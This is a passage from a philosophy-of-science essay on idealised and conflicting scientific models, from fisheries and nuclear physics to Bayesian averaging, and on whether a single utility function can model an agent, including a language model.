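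Orzack and Sober objected that agreement among false models proves nothing. Levins replied that if the models share a core of assumptions and cover every admissible alternative for the others, their agreement proves that the result follows from the core. If they cover only some alternatives, their agreement just raises our confidence that it does. Either way, biologists still have to test whether the core is true.

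### Three reasons to idealise

Weisberg, in *Forty years of 'the strategy'* (2006), reads Levins's paper as mainly a defence of using multiple idealised models. This practice became one of the three kinds of idealisation in his classification, which is based on why scientists introduce falsehoods. In Galilean idealisation, they introduce them to make a calculation possible, and expect to remove them when their methods improve. In minimalist idealisation, they include only the main causes of what they want to explain, even if they could include more. In multiple-models idealisation, they build several models of one target, which may contradict each other, because no single model serves all their purposes. Elliott-Graves and Weisberg, in *Idealization* (2014), argue that each kind needs its own justification.

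Fisheries show why someone might want several models. Fishing in the Adriatic fell during the First World War, and sharks and other predators made up an unusually large share of the catch. Weisberg's page *models and modeling* describes how the mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with a model of just two species that meet at random. In Volterra's equations, the average number of predators depends on how fast the prey multiply, and the average number of prey depends on how fast the predators die. Fishing slows the growth of the prey and kills predators, so less fishing means more predators and fewer prey.

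An official could not use these equations to set next year's cod quota. She would need a local model based on measurements, like the ones Levins's fishery biologists built. But such a model would not explain why predators in every sea should gain from a pause in fishing. Merging the two models would not help the official or the theorist much, because they have different questions.

Walmsley, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, argues that Weisberg's multiple-models category misdescribes ensemble modelling, in which forecasters run many models and compare or combine the results. Veit (2023), in *Model anarchism*, doubts that any general classification will help, because scientists use models in too many ways. The role of a falsehood can also change. Computers have made the small-angle formula unnecessary for calculations, but teachers still use it because it shows clearly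 that a pendulum's period hardly depends on the width of small swings.

### Why a falsehood can help

On the philosopher Michael Strevens's account, a falsehood in a model does no harm if it concerns something that makes no difference to the outcome. He divides an idealised model into a part that correctly describes the causes that made a difference and a false part that indicates which factors made none. When a physicist assumes that a heavy pendulum swings in a vacuum, she is in effect pointing out that air hardly affects a few small swings. Sober and the philosopher Mehmet Elgin suggested testing a falsehood by correcting it and seeing whether the prediction changes much. The small-angle formula passes this test at 5 degrees but fails it at 90.

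Angela Potochnik argues that falsehoods in a model can help make a causal pattern visible. For example, weather and disease affect how many sharks there are in a given year, but including them in a model would make it harder to see how fishing affects predators in general. According to Luo and Chua's *De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (2026), she holds that some idealisations are permanent because scientists do not even aim to remove them.

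Collin Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that many of the best scientific models cannot be divided into true and false parts. One of his examples is the ideal gas law:

*PV* = *nRT*

*P* is the pressure of a gas, *V* its volume, *T* its temperature and *n* the amount of gas, while *R* is a constant. If we heat a sealed container from 300 to 330 kelvin, the pressure should rise by 10%. Physicists explain the law by treating the gas as many molecules in random motion. They assume, among other things, that the molecules take up no room, exert no forces on each other and have statistically independent velocities. No real gas satisfies all these assumptions, but they let physicists apply the central limit theorem, a result about large numbers of independent random quantities, and so describe the velocities with a bell curve. Averaging over the molecules then gives the behaviour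 of the gas as a whole.

Rice thinks there is no answer to what the ideal gas law would look like without its false assumptions, because physicists could no longer apply the mathematics that the explanation depends on. Even the link between temperature and pressure, which may seem to be the accurate part, can be derived only from a picture that is wrong about most of what happens in a real gas. Rice calls such a model a holistic distortion.

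One step in this argument is weaker than Rice suggests. In classical physics, the velocities in a gas at equilibrium follow the same bell curve whether or not the molecules attract or repel each other, so that result does not depend on assuming there are no forces between them. But physicists do need the assumption to get from the velocities to the exact law.

Rice explains why the law works by appealing to universality, the fact that systems made of very different things can behave alike on a large scale. Real gases and the imaginary one belong to a class in which pressure depends on temperature in much the same way, though for different reasons. Physicists can therefore use the imaginary gas to work out how a real one would respond to heating. Rice says they may do this before anyone has explained why the class exists, but they still need some evidence that the real gas belongs to the class,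 and it may belong only under certain conditions.

### Correcting false models

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin argued that scientists can justify an idealised model by gradually putting back the complications. On this view, false models are waypoints, which scientists correct as their knowledge and computing power grow. The ideal gas law is a good case for this reply. In the nineteenth century Johannes van der Waals proposed a more accurate equation:

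(*P* + *an*²/*V*²)(*V* − *nb*) = *nRT*

Here *a* represents the attraction between molecules and *b* the room they take up, and each gas has its own values. If both are zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law. For one mole (44 grams) of carbon dioxide at 300 kelvin in a 25-litre container, the two equations give pressures that differ by less than half a percent. In a half-litre container, the ideal gas law gives about 50 bar and van der Waals's equation about 40.

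Luo and Chua point out that the comparison shows physicists may use the ideal gas law at low pressure and high temperature. Van der Waals's equation is also false, since it treats molecules as featureless hard spheres, but a correction can show where an earlier model fails without being entirely true itself. Rice can reply that correcting the assumptions produces a different model, and that the original still has no separable true part. Even so, physicists have found the law's limits without separating its true parts from its false ones.

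The waypoint reply works best when a falsehood corresponds to a quantity that scientists can adjust and the results change smoothly as that quantity approaches its real value. For example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom ignored relativity. Arnold Sommerfeld added relativity a few years later, which let him predict finer details of the light that hydrogen gives off. For electrons much slower than light, his results reduce to Bohr's.

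Other false assumptions are harder to correct. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry, because physicists could not otherwise solve the equations. The models contained singularities, places where the theory breaks down, and physicists long thought these might only be a product of the symmetry. They could not relax the assumption bit by bit, so Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking used different mathematics to prove that singularities arise under much more general conditions. As in Levins's method, a second approach with different simplifications supported a result of the first.

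Some cases, such as boiling, remain in dispute. When water boils, its density changes abruptly, but the standard mathematics gives a perfectly abrupt change only for infinitely many molecules. Rice concludes that the false assumption of an infinite number is essential to the explanation. Luo and Chua side with philosophers who think a very large finite number is enough. Knuuttila and Morgan (2019), in *Deidealization*, argue more generally that scientists rarely start from a full description and simplify it, so they often have no series of steps to reverse.

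Computing power removes only some of the reasons for idealising. Computers can now solve equations that were impractical to solve in 1966, but people still have to measure the hundreds of quantities that go into them, and the results can still be hard to understand. Levins added in 1993 that very large models of epidemics and the world economy had not made noticeably more precise predictions than simpler ones.

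### Judging a model by purpose and range

Whichever account of distortion is right, a false model is useful only for some purposes and under some conditions. Luo and Chua point out that a stick figure is accurate enough for studying how people's limbs swing as they walk, but useless for studying their facial expressions. The purpose determines how much error we can tolerate, but the size of the error is a matter of fact. A clockmaker and a student may want different degrees of accuracy from a model of a pendulum, but the time the pendulum takes to swing doesn't depend on what they want.

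We can trust a model in new conditions only if we have tested it there or have another reason to expect it to hold, such as agreement with a better model. Suppose a student times many pendulums but never lets one swing wider than 5 degrees. The small-angle formula fits all her measurements, and she concludes that the width of the swing makes no difference. She cannot tell from her data that the formula's period is 15% too low at 90 degrees. An observer could make the same mistake with a utility function that fits an agent's recorded choices.

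A model's success also does not show that it is true, even within its range. Bohr's model predicted the wavelengths of hydrogen's light very closely, although electrons do not travel around the nucleus in definite orbits as he supposed. The model failed for helium, which has just one more electron.

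## When several models of one thing cannot be combined

Scientists often keep several models of the same thing, because a false model works only for some purposes and under some conditions. Critics of the single utility function sometimes make a stronger claim, that an agent may need several descriptions that nobody could merge into one. To judge whether anything is like that, we need to separate three claims.

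The weakest claim is plurality, which means only that scientists use several models of one target. Veit argues in *Model Pluralism* (2019) that they need several for almost any aspect of what they study. Such models may fit together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Pluralism* (2021), astronomers model the puzzling features of a radio source one at a time and then combine the results into an overall model.

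A stronger claim is that the models are inconsistent, meaning they cannot all be true. Chakravartty (2010), in *Perspectivism, inconsistent models, and contrastive explanation*, gives the example of water, which physicists treat as a continuous fluid to explain waves but as a collection of separate particles to explain how a chemical spreads through it.

The strongest claim is that some models are non-integrable, meaning that no single consistent model could replace them without losing what each is good for. The philosophers Stephen Kellert, Helen Longino and Kenneth Waters wrote in 2006 that some phenomena require several accounts that "cannot be integrated with one another without loss of content", a passage Massimi quotes in *Stéphanie Ruphy, 'Scientific Pluralism Reconsidered'*.

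Inconsistent models can still be integrable, as maps show. The Mercator projection keeps the shapes of countries roughly right but makes Greenland look about as big as Africa, though Africa is fourteen times larger. The Peters projection gets the areas right but distorts the shapes. Mathematicians have proved that no flat map can get both right everywhere. A globe gets both right, and cartographers can calculate either map from it. So before calling two models non-integrable, we have to say what kinds of model could count as a replacement.

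### Two models of the atomic nucleus

*One Phenomenon, Many Models*, a 2011 article by the philosopher Margaret Morrison, discusses the atomic nucleus, which has become a standard example. A nucleus consists of protons and neutrons, which physicists call nucleons. Its binding energy is the energy needed to pull all the nucleons apart, usually measured in millions of electronvolts (MeV).

The liquid-drop model treats the nucleus as a drop of dense fluid that cannot be compressed. For a nucleus with *Z* protons and *A* nucleons in total, one standard version gives the binding energy as

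*B* = 15.75*A* − 17.8*A*^(2/3) − 0.711*Z*²/*A*^(1/3) − 23.7(*A* − 2*Z*)²/*A*

plus a small term that depends on whether the numbers of protons and neutrons are odd or even. The first term is proportional to the number of nucleons because each attracts only its near neighbours. The second allows for nucleons at the surface, which have fewer neighbours. The third represents the electrical repulsion between protons, and the fourth the cost of having unequal numbers of protons and neutrons. Physicists choose the constants to fit measured binding energies. For uranium-238, which has 92 protons, the formula gives about 1,804 MeV, and the measured value is about 1,802.

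The model also explains fission. If a uranium-238 nucleus splits into equal halves, the two small drops have more surface than the large one, and creating that extra surface requires 178 MeV. But the protons in one half are now far from those in the other, which releases 359 MeV, so the split releases about 180 MeV overall. The nucleus doesn't split at once because it must first stretch, which takes about 6 MeV.

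In the shell model, each nucleon moves almost independently in an average field produced by all the others. Quantum mechanics restricts it to certain energy levels, and each level holds a limited number of nucleons. The levels come in groups, called shells, with gaps between them. A nucleus is unusually stable if its protons or neutrons exactly fill a set of shells, which happens at 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 and 126. Lead-208 has 82 protons and 126 neutrons. The liquid-drop formula gives it a binding energy of about 1,624 MeV, while the measured value is about 1,636. The error is less than 1%, but it is twice the energy needed to start uranium splitting, and the formula does not give nuclei any extra stability for having 82 protons or 126 neutrons.

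The liquid-drop and shell models of the nucleus conflict over how nucleons behave. *A New Fundamental Duality in Nuclei and its Implications for Quantum Mechanics* (Abbas, 2008) contrasts the strongly interacting nucleons required by the liquid-drop model, which behave like a classical liquid, with the weakly interacting quantum particles of the shell model. A molecule in a liquid keeps bumping into its neighbours, but a nucleon in the shell model can cross the whole nucleus undisturbed.

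Massimi's *Perspectival modeling* (2018) explains why this troubles scientific realists, who think that successful science tells us what the world is like. A realist can accept that each model is only partly true. But if the models attribute incompatible essential properties to the nucleus, and each is right, the nucleus would have to be two contradictory things. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science*, Morrison argues that we can't explain this conflict away by saying that each model selects different features of the nucleus.

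Physicists had already been combining the models for decades when *Nuclear lattice model and the electronic configuration of the chemical elements* (2011) concluded from their contradictory assumptions that nobody can combine them.

Part of the conflict is also only apparent. Two protons, or two neutrons, cannot occupy the same quantum state. Most collisions inside a nucleus would knock nucleons into states that others already occupy, so these collisions do not happen. Nucleons can therefore exert strong forces on each other and still travel a long way undisturbed. The review *Emergence* (2025) traces the shell model to a theory of this kind, in which the model's particles are quasiparticles. A quasiparticle is a nucleon together with its effects on its surroundings, and quasiparticles interact only weakly.

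### Strutinsky's shell correction

By the 1960s physicists had tried several ways of adding shells to the liquid drop. Simply adding up the energies of the nucleons in the shell model does not work, because this counts the force between each pair of nucleons twice. The totals went badly wrong for stretched nuclei, which are the ones that matter for fission. In 1966 the physicist Vilen Strutinsky found a solution, which his former colleague Brack (2010), in *Vilen Mitrofanovich Strutinsky's impact on nuclear and many particle physics*, describes. Strutinsky took the bulk of the energy from the drop and only the irregularities from the shell model:

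*E* = *E*(drop) + (sum of shell-model energies − smoothed sum)

The smoothed sum is roughly what the total would be if the levels were spread out evenly instead of bunched into shells. Suppose a toy nucleus has three levels at energy 2, three at 5 and three at 8, with room for one nucleon in each. The smoothed version has one level at each whole number from 1 to 9. Three nucleons have a total energy of 6 in both versions. Four have 11 in the bunched version and 10 in the smoothed one, five have 16 and 15, and six have 21 in both. The correction is the bunched total minus the smoothed one, which is 0 for three or six nucleons and 1 for four or five. It is lowest when a shell is full, and a nucleus with lower energy is more stable.

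Strutinsky applied the method to a typical heavy nucleus from the group that includes uranium. He found that as the nucleus stretches, its energy rises, falls into a second valley about 3 MeV above the starting point, and rises again. A liquid drop alone has no second valley. The second valley explained the fission isomer, a long-lived stretched state that experimenters had discovered but theorists had not understood. The method also gives accurate binding energies. *Macroscopic-Microscopic Mass Models* describes a 1992 version with a typical error of 0.669 MeV across 1,654 nuclei, although physicists had adjusted its constants to fit those same nuclei.

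A sceptic could call this bookkeeping, since we can add any two amounts of energy whether or not the models behind them make sense together. *The Fission Barrier of Heaviest Nuclei From a Macroscopic-Microscopic Perspective* (2022) describes the usual procedure. Physicists take the smooth part of the energy from the drop model and the levels from a convenient shell model, then readjust the drop model's constants until the total fits the measurements. This gives the sceptic some support, because the adjusted constants may absorb errors that the theory does not explain.

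The best reason to call it integration is that one underlying theory explains why the sum works. In this theory, the energy of a nucleus depends on its density, which is how its nucleons are distributed in space. If we start from a smooth density close to the real one, the real energy equals the energy at the smooth density, plus a correction proportional to the difference between the two densities, plus terms in the square and higher powers of that difference. If the difference is about a tenth, its square is only about a hundredth. The drop supplies the first part and the shell correction the second. Brack reports that in computer tests, the remaining terms were less than about 1 MeV, except in small nuclei.

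Physicists disagree about when this justification became complete. Brack considers the result rigorously proved from the principles of the older theory. Qi (2026), in *Rigorous proof of the Strutinsky energy theorem*, objects that the older argument switched between two different fields for the nucleons to move in, one calculated from the forces between them and the other chosen to fit data. Qi instead starts from the total energy and shows that using an approximate field affects only the small squared terms.

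Strutinsky's method is therefore more than bookkeeping, at least for the energies and shapes of nuclei. It treats both models as approximations to a single account of interacting nucleons, so nobody who uses it has to believe that the nucleus is a classical fluid full of independent particles. Something may still be lost, because the liquid-drop model alone shows more simply why fission releases energy. But a physicist can use the combined method for accuracy and keep the liquid-drop model for teaching, just as physicists still teach the small-angle pendulum formula.

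### Dividing up the causes of behaviour

Longino bases her case for permanent pluralism on research into human behaviour. In *Studying Human Behavior* (2013), she compares approaches to aggression and sexual orientation, including behavioural genetics, neuroscience and research on people's social surroundings. She argues that these approaches divide the possible causes differently. Each measures some causes and has to hold the others fixed or group them together, so the results do not combine into one account.

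Twin studies show how this happens. Identical twins share all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose aggression scores correlate at 0.6 between identical twins and 0.4 between fraternal twins. The standard calculation doubles the difference and attributes 40% of the variation to genes. It attributes 20% to surroundings that make twins alike and the remaining 40% to everything else, including measurement error.

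Now suppose a study of families attributes 15% of the variation to harsh parenting. We can't add this to the 40% for genes and say we have explained 55%. If parents treat both twins harshly, the twin study counts the effect under shared surroundings. If they are harsh to only one twin, it counts the effect under everything else. And if a child's inherited irritability provokes the harshness, it counts the effect under genes. The 15% is spread across all three of the twin study's categories, and neither study shows in what proportions.

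On Longino's view, even a study that measured genes and parenting in the same families would just divide the causes in another way, and would still have to leave some out. This shows that we can't simply add up the existing results, but it doesn't rule out a better set of categories that could cover them. Longino thinks the plurality is permanent because the world is so complex. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Potochnik instead traces lasting divisions in biology to researchers' different interests. If she is right, the divisions could last even if one account could in principle cover everything.

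The philosopher Sandra Mitchell expects scientists to integrate models one case at a time. Her main example, in *Why integrative pluralism?*, is how insect colonies divide their work. A honeybee queen mates with many males, so her workers differ genetically. Some start on a task sooner than others, so the colony can divide its work without any bee in charge. This explanation often fails for ants, whose colonies tend to be less diverse, although biologists have found one ant species nearly as diverse as honeybees.

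Mitchell therefore keeps several models of possible causes, each describing what one cause could contribute. These models do not compete, because different causes may operate in different species. But she thinks there is only one correct integrated explanation for honeybees, and another for leaf-cutting ants, so explanations of a particular case can compete. To find the right one, biologists must work out which causes are present in that species and how they interact, and there is no general method for doing this.

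The difference between the two philosophers' examples helps explain their disagreement. Biologists can describe genetic diversity in a hive as a separate cause and then combine it with others, whereas the "genetic" share in a twin study is a total that already includes effects passing through parents, schools and friends. Models are easier to integrate when they describe separate causes than when each has already divided up the whole result in its own way. Strutinsky's method also fits Mitchell's view, because he first removed the part of the shell-model energy that the liquid-drop model already covered.

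### Models as perspectives

The philosopher Ronald Giere accepted that models conflict but denied that this makes them mere tools. His 2006 account, which he called perspectivism, compares models to ways of seeing. What a person sees depends on both the world and human eyes, so an animal with different eyes would see the same world differently. Similarly, a CAT scan uses X-rays to show the brain's structure, while a PET scan uses gamma rays to show its activity. Giere thought scientists could claim that a model resembles its target in certain respects and well enough for their purposes, but not that it is simply true.

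The scans do not contradict each other, however, and hospitals have machines that overlay them. Chakravartty points out that a partial description can be true without qualification, just as we can correctly describe the front of a house without mentioning the back. Perspectivism is more controversial where models conflict. Morrison objects that it then amounts to instrumentalism, the view that models are useful for calculation but do not describe what things are like. If the nucleus is a fluid from one perspective and a set of independent particles from another, we still don't know what it is.

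Chakravartty resolves the conflict between models by treating them as sources of consistent facts about how a thing behaves in different circumstances. Salt dissolves in fresh water but not in water that is already saturated with salt, and these facts are consistent because the conditions differ. Similarly, a heavy nucleus can stretch and split much as a liquid drop does, and nuclei with 82 protons are unusually stable. We can know such facts before we have a theory that explains them together. But many realists want more than a list of behaviours, because the list may leave out what produces them.

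Massimi defends a different kind of perspectivism, in which models help scientists explore what might be true. Her examples in *Perspectival modeling* come from the search for new particles at CERN, the European physics laboratory. Physicists there use many incompatible models of particles that may not exist, and experiments gradually rule possibilities out. The incompatibility is harmless because nobody claims that the models all describe something real.

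This is harder to apply to the nucleus, which certainly exists. Massimi's later book *Perspectival Realism* (2022) includes nuclear physics and treats models as a basis for conditional claims. The review *Perspectival Realism by Michela Massimi* gives the example that if we conceive of the nucleus in terms of the shell model, we should expect nuclei with magic numbers (2, 8, 20 and so on) to be stable. A similar claim based on the liquid-drop model would not contradict this one, because it would start from a different assumption. But physicists also need to know which assumption to rely on in a particular calculation, and Strutinsky's method is more useful for that than the conditionals are.

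### Inconsistency as unfinished science

Other philosophers treat contradictory models as a temporary stage. They think it makes sense for a scientific community to pursue rival explanations while nobody knows which is right, but that it should expect to drop most of them. The history of nuclear physics partly supports this. When physicists established the shell model in 1949, it seemed to contradict the liquid drop model. In the early 1950s Aage Bohr and Ben Mottelson began to join the two by describing nucleons that move in shells inside a nucleus that can change shape as a drop does. Strutinsky combined the models' energies in 1966, and physicists were still improving the justification for doing so sixty years later.

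Scientists also sometimes keep using contradictory models after they have learned how to reconcile them. Physicists know that water consists of molecules, and they can explain why so many molecules together flow like a continuous fluid. They still use the fluid equations for waves, because tracking every molecule would be infeasible. The continued use of inconsistent models is therefore weak evidence that no single account is possible, since scientists may already have one that is too cumbersome to use.

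The view that unification will come also has a weakness, since its defenders can always say that the unifying theory has not arrived yet. Longino's opponents cannot point to a theory that unifies the approaches to aggression as the theory of interacting nucleons unified the liquid-drop and shell models of the nucleus. Until someone produces one, it is reasonable to say that the approaches have not been integrated. Saying that they cannot be integrated requires a further argument, like the proof about flat maps, and even that proof covers only one kind of map.

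### Averaging over models

Bayesian statisticians, who treat probabilities as degrees of belief and update them on evidence, can use several models without merging them. They give each model a probability of being true and average the models' predictions:

P(*y*) = P(*M*₁)P(*y* | *M*₁) + P(*M*₂)P(*y* | *M*₂) + …

Here P(*M*₁) is the probability that the first model is true, and P(*y* | *M*₁) is the probability it gives outcome *y*. Suppose an official is considering a cod quota. One model of the fishery gives a 10% chance that the stock will collapse, and another gives 50%. If she thinks the first is 75% likely to be true and the second 25%, her own estimate should be 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.2, or 20%. Then a survey produces a result to which the first model had given a probability of 0.2 and the second 0.6. Multiplying each model's weight by the probability it gave this result yields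 0.15 for both, so the models are now equally likely. If their forecasts of collapse haven't changed, her estimate rises to 30%.

To be combined, models must make predictions about the same outcomes, though they can disagree about everything behind those outcomes. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) simulates scientists choosing between two eighteenth-century theories of burning. In one, burning releases a substance called phlogiston, and in the other, it absorbs oxygen. Each theory has its own hidden quantity, but both predict how much burning occurs, how much gas is taken up and how the solid's mass changes. The simulated scientists can therefore compare and average the predictions.

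The average prediction may be one that neither theory supports. At the start of the simulation, the phlogiston theory predicted a change in mass of −1 and the oxygen theory predicted +1. Each theory had a probability of one half, so the average prediction was zero, although both theories implied that the mass would change. The full probability distribution would have two separate peaks, with little probability near zero if each theory's prediction had little uncertainty.

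Longino's approaches do not naturally measure the same outcome. A twin study estimates shares of variation in a population, while a neuroscientist may measure how one person's brain responds to a threat. Researchers could pick a common outcome, such as whether someone will be convicted of assault by age thirty, and use each approach to forecast it. The average of these forecasts might be good, but it would leave out most of what each approach explains.

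Averaging by probability also assumes that one of the models might be true. If every model is an idealisation, and so deliberately false, each has zero probability of being literally true. The calculation still produces weights, but they can be misleading. Suppose one model of a fishery works well in cold years, when it assigns a probability of 0.8 to what happens, and badly in warm years, when it assigns 0.2. A second model does the reverse. If they start with equal weights, after eight cold years and two warm ones the first model has a weight of more than 99.9%. The official will rely on it almost entirely in the next warm year, when the other model would be much better.

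She could give the models different weights in warm and cold years. This would solve the problem, but only because she would have built a larger model that specifies when each smaller one applies. Statisticians can also choose the weights that best predict data not used to fit the models, instead of treating the weights as probabilities that each model is true. This method, called stacking, works with false models, but the models must still predict the same outcomes, and there must be enough data from the conditions that matter.

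A weighted average of two numerical predictions always lies within the range between them, so if both models underestimate the binding energy of lead, every average of them will too. Strutinsky succeeded because he worked out which part of the energy the drop model and the shell model could each account for and added the parts together, rather than treating the models as rivals, one of which might be true.

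## A utility function as a scientific model of an agent

An observer who fits a utility function to an agent's choices is building a scientific model of that agent. If agents are like fisheries or human societies, one such model may not be enough. Critics of the single utility function can put this as an argument:

1. A complex system usually needs several models, each of which distorts it in some way.
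2. Often nobody can merge those models into one without losing what each is good for.
3. Agents are complex systems.
4. So we should not expect a single utility function to describe an agent fully.

### How strong the argument is

Philosophers of science tend to write about fisheries, atomic nuclei and human aggression because the models of them conflict, so these examples can't show that complex systems *usually* need several models. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, but an engineer who only wants to know its pressure can use the ideal gas law. One model is enough because the behaviour she cares about is simple, even though many parts produce it.

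The same point weakens the objection that agents are too complex to be described by a utility function. A large language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, and nobody fully understands how they produce a sentence. Its choices between outcomes might still follow one stable ranking, or they might change with every rewording of the question. We can find out which only by studying the choices.

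The claim about merging is the weakest of the three. Physicists did combine the liquid-drop and shell models of the nucleus. Nobody has yet combined the approaches to aggression that Longino studied, but that doesn't show it can't be done. Merging utility functions is almost too easy, because an observer can turn several into one by including the context in the description of each outcome.

The conclusion also needs repair. No scientific model describes its target fully, so the conclusion is true of every model, not just utility functions. A critic should instead claim that, for some purpose we care about, several models would describe the agent noticeably better than one utility function. That could be true of only some AIs.

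Even the repaired argument leaves room for utility functions, because someone who favours using several models can include a utility function among them, as Bales does with expected-utility theory. A defender can accept the whole argument and treat the utility function the way physicists treat the small-angle formula, which is false but works within a certain range. This is a good reply for anyone who wants to predict an assistant's choices in situations like those already studied. It helps less with forecasts about far more powerful AI in new situations, because those forecasts depend on the function holding well outside the range where anyone has tested it.

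The argument also doesn't establish what an agent consists of. Cartographers need both the Mercator and the Peters projection, but the Earth does not have a Mercator part and a Peters part. Describing an AI could likewise require four utility functions even if the AI works as a single mechanism that responds to its surroundings in a complicated way. The claim that an agent is made up of several smaller agents or world-models needs evidence about how the agent works internally.

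### The intentional stance

Dennett's intentional stance lets an observer describe an agent's goals without settling what the agent is made of. He distinguished it from two other ways of predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. From the design stance, she assumes that the system will work as its makers intended, as most people do with an alarm clock. From the intentional stance, she treats the system as rational, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to further those goals. *The relevance of ontological commitments* (2014) quotes part of Dennett's description of this method and remarks on how much such a simple method can predict.

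A chess computer's opponents can predict that it won't give away its queen for nothing, even though few of them have read its program and nobody can follow every electron in it. Dennett thought doubts about whether the computer really has beliefs and desires were misplaced. In a passage quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), he explains that his definition of an intentional system requires only that we can explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it.

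Recent work extends this idea to agency in general. Hallgren (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance*, treats calling something an agent as a way of compressing its behaviour into a short description that predicts well. His main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest path through a maze to food. A control theorist describes each tube of the mould as correcting its density towards a target:

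d*ρᵢ*/d*t* = α(*ρᵢ*\* − *ρᵢ*) + β × (sum of *ρⱼ* − *ρᵢ* over neighbouring tubes)

*ρᵢ* is the density in tube *i*, and *ρᵢ*\* is its target. α sets the strength of the correction, and β sets the strength of the flow between tubes. This description does not assume that the mould has a memory or a plan. A developmental biologist treats regions of the mould as small agents that sense food and coordinate with their neighbours, and so expects the mould to adapt to unfamiliar challenges. A computer scientist studies the mould as an algorithm and asks how its search time grows with the size of the maze. A cognitive scientist would probably deny that the mould is an agent.

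Hallgren concludes that none of these descriptions is simply wrong, since each predicts well in some settings. But they differ in more than emphasis. The control theorist's version implies that the mould will not improve with practice, so it would be wrong on that point if the mould did improve. Hallgren also compares choosing a description to the choice physicists make between following a gas's molecules and following its temperature and pressure. Physicists can derive much of the second description from the first, so the comparison supports using several models but not the claim that nobody can merge them.

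Some mathematical work sets a lower standard than good prediction. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) requires only that a system's physical behaviour be consistent with that of a rational agent that has beliefs and a goal but can't observe everything around it. Many descriptions of the same system can usually meet this standard, as *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) notes.

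This freedom is a particular problem with language models. When a dog creeps towards an unattended sandwich, we can infer what it believes because we already know that dogs like food. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we are often unsure of both a language model's goals and its beliefs, so its behaviour is open to far more interpretations. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) makes one part of the problem testable. If a language model acts as if it had a belief, a single number for the strength of that belief should be enough to reconstruct its answers to several different questions. The study found that the probabilities language models state are fairly good measures of such beliefs, especially in the most capable models.

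### Two agents behind the same choices

Even unlimited data about an agent's choices would sometimes fit two interpretations. Aronowitz's *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent* describes a diner choosing between Xi'an noodles and eggplant, who slightly prefers the eggplant. She then notices a third dish, Lanzhou noodles, which she has always liked less than Xi'an noodles. She doesn't want the Lanzhou noodles, but with all three dishes to consider, she begins to lean towards the Xi'an noodles.

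Psychologists have documented many reversals like this. If each choice reveals a preference, the diner violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that adding a third option should not reverse a preference between the first two. (This is different from the independence axiom, which concerns lotteries.) If she always picks the dish with the highest number, no utility function that gives each dish one fixed number can match both choices.

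The psychologist Andrew Howes and colleagues proposed that people in such cases have fixed utilities but can take only noisy readings of them, by estimating how good an option is and by comparing options with each other. Suppose the diner's utilities for dishes run from 0 to 10, with every value equally common. She knows the eggplant is worth 6.5 to her. The Xi'an noodles are worth 8, but from her reading she can conclude only that they are worth either 4 or 8, with equal probability. Her estimate is therefore 6, and she picks the eggplant.

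When she sees the Lanzhou noodles, she can tell at once that they are worse than the Xi'an noodles. A random dish would be worse with probability 0.8 if the Xi'an noodles were worth 8, but only 0.4 if they were worth 4. The comparison makes 8 twice as likely as 4, so her estimate rises to ⅔ × 8 + ⅓ × 4, or about 6.7. She now picks the Xi'an noodles, although her utilities haven't changed.

Aronowitz calls this the structural model because it puts a barrier inside the agent, between her preferences and the part of her that decides. She then adapts an idea from the philosopher Thomas Icard to build a rival model. It keeps every calculation but identifies the diner's preferences with her disposition to produce certain readings, rather than with fixed values behind them, which need not exist anywhere in her. Icard's analogy is a Galton box, in which balls fall through evenly spaced pegs and pile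 up in the shape of a bell curve. Each ball's final position is a sample from the curve, even though the curve isn't stored anywhere in the box.

This dispositional model predicts the same choices as the structural one but describes the diner differently. In the structural model, she always prefers the Xi'an noodles but has poor access to her own tastes. She decides as well as she can, and when she orders eggplant she acts against her preference. In the dispositional model, she always orders what she prefers, but her preference depends on the menu.

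Aronowitz doubts that decision theory can settle which model is right, since its arguments concern only which choices an agent makes in which circumstances. Brain research might help a little, because finding a tidy ranking stored in the diner's brain would count against the dispositional model. But failing to find one would not refute the structural model, because decision theory doesn't require stored preferences to take any particular form. Simplicity favours one model only in extreme cases. If the diner's choices varied wildly, the structural model would leave a "tiny agent" inside her with hardly any information about her tastes, and the dispositional model would explain more. If her choices barely varied, it would be simpler to attribute a single ranking to her.

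No choice data could separate Aronowitz's two models because she gave them identical mathematics. Rival descriptions of an AI, such as those of Claude in the Reddit experiment, are rarely that close. If an observer asks a question many times, random noise averages out, but a steady effect of the menu or the task does not. Aronowitz accepts that the structural model suits agents whose choices settle on one ranking as they take more samples. If the diner reflects for an hour and her readings improve until she knows that the Xi'an noodles are worth 8, she will order them from either menu. If she still switches after that hour, a defender of fixed preferences has to add a lasting bias, and it becomes simpler to say that her preferences depend on the menu. Researchers can run this test more easily on a language model than on a diner, because they can repeat a question without the language model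 remembering its last answer.

### How to make any behaviour consistent

A more basic worry, which Bales shares, is that some utility function fits whatever an agent does. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an AI Impacts essay responding to the AI researcher Rohin Shah, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature's utility function equals 1 if it does what it in fact does in each situation.

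Observers can do something similar with choices that depend on context. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could be climbing. We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two outcomes. Maurice then ranks staying at home without cowardice first, Rome second, mountaineering third and staying at home as a coward last.

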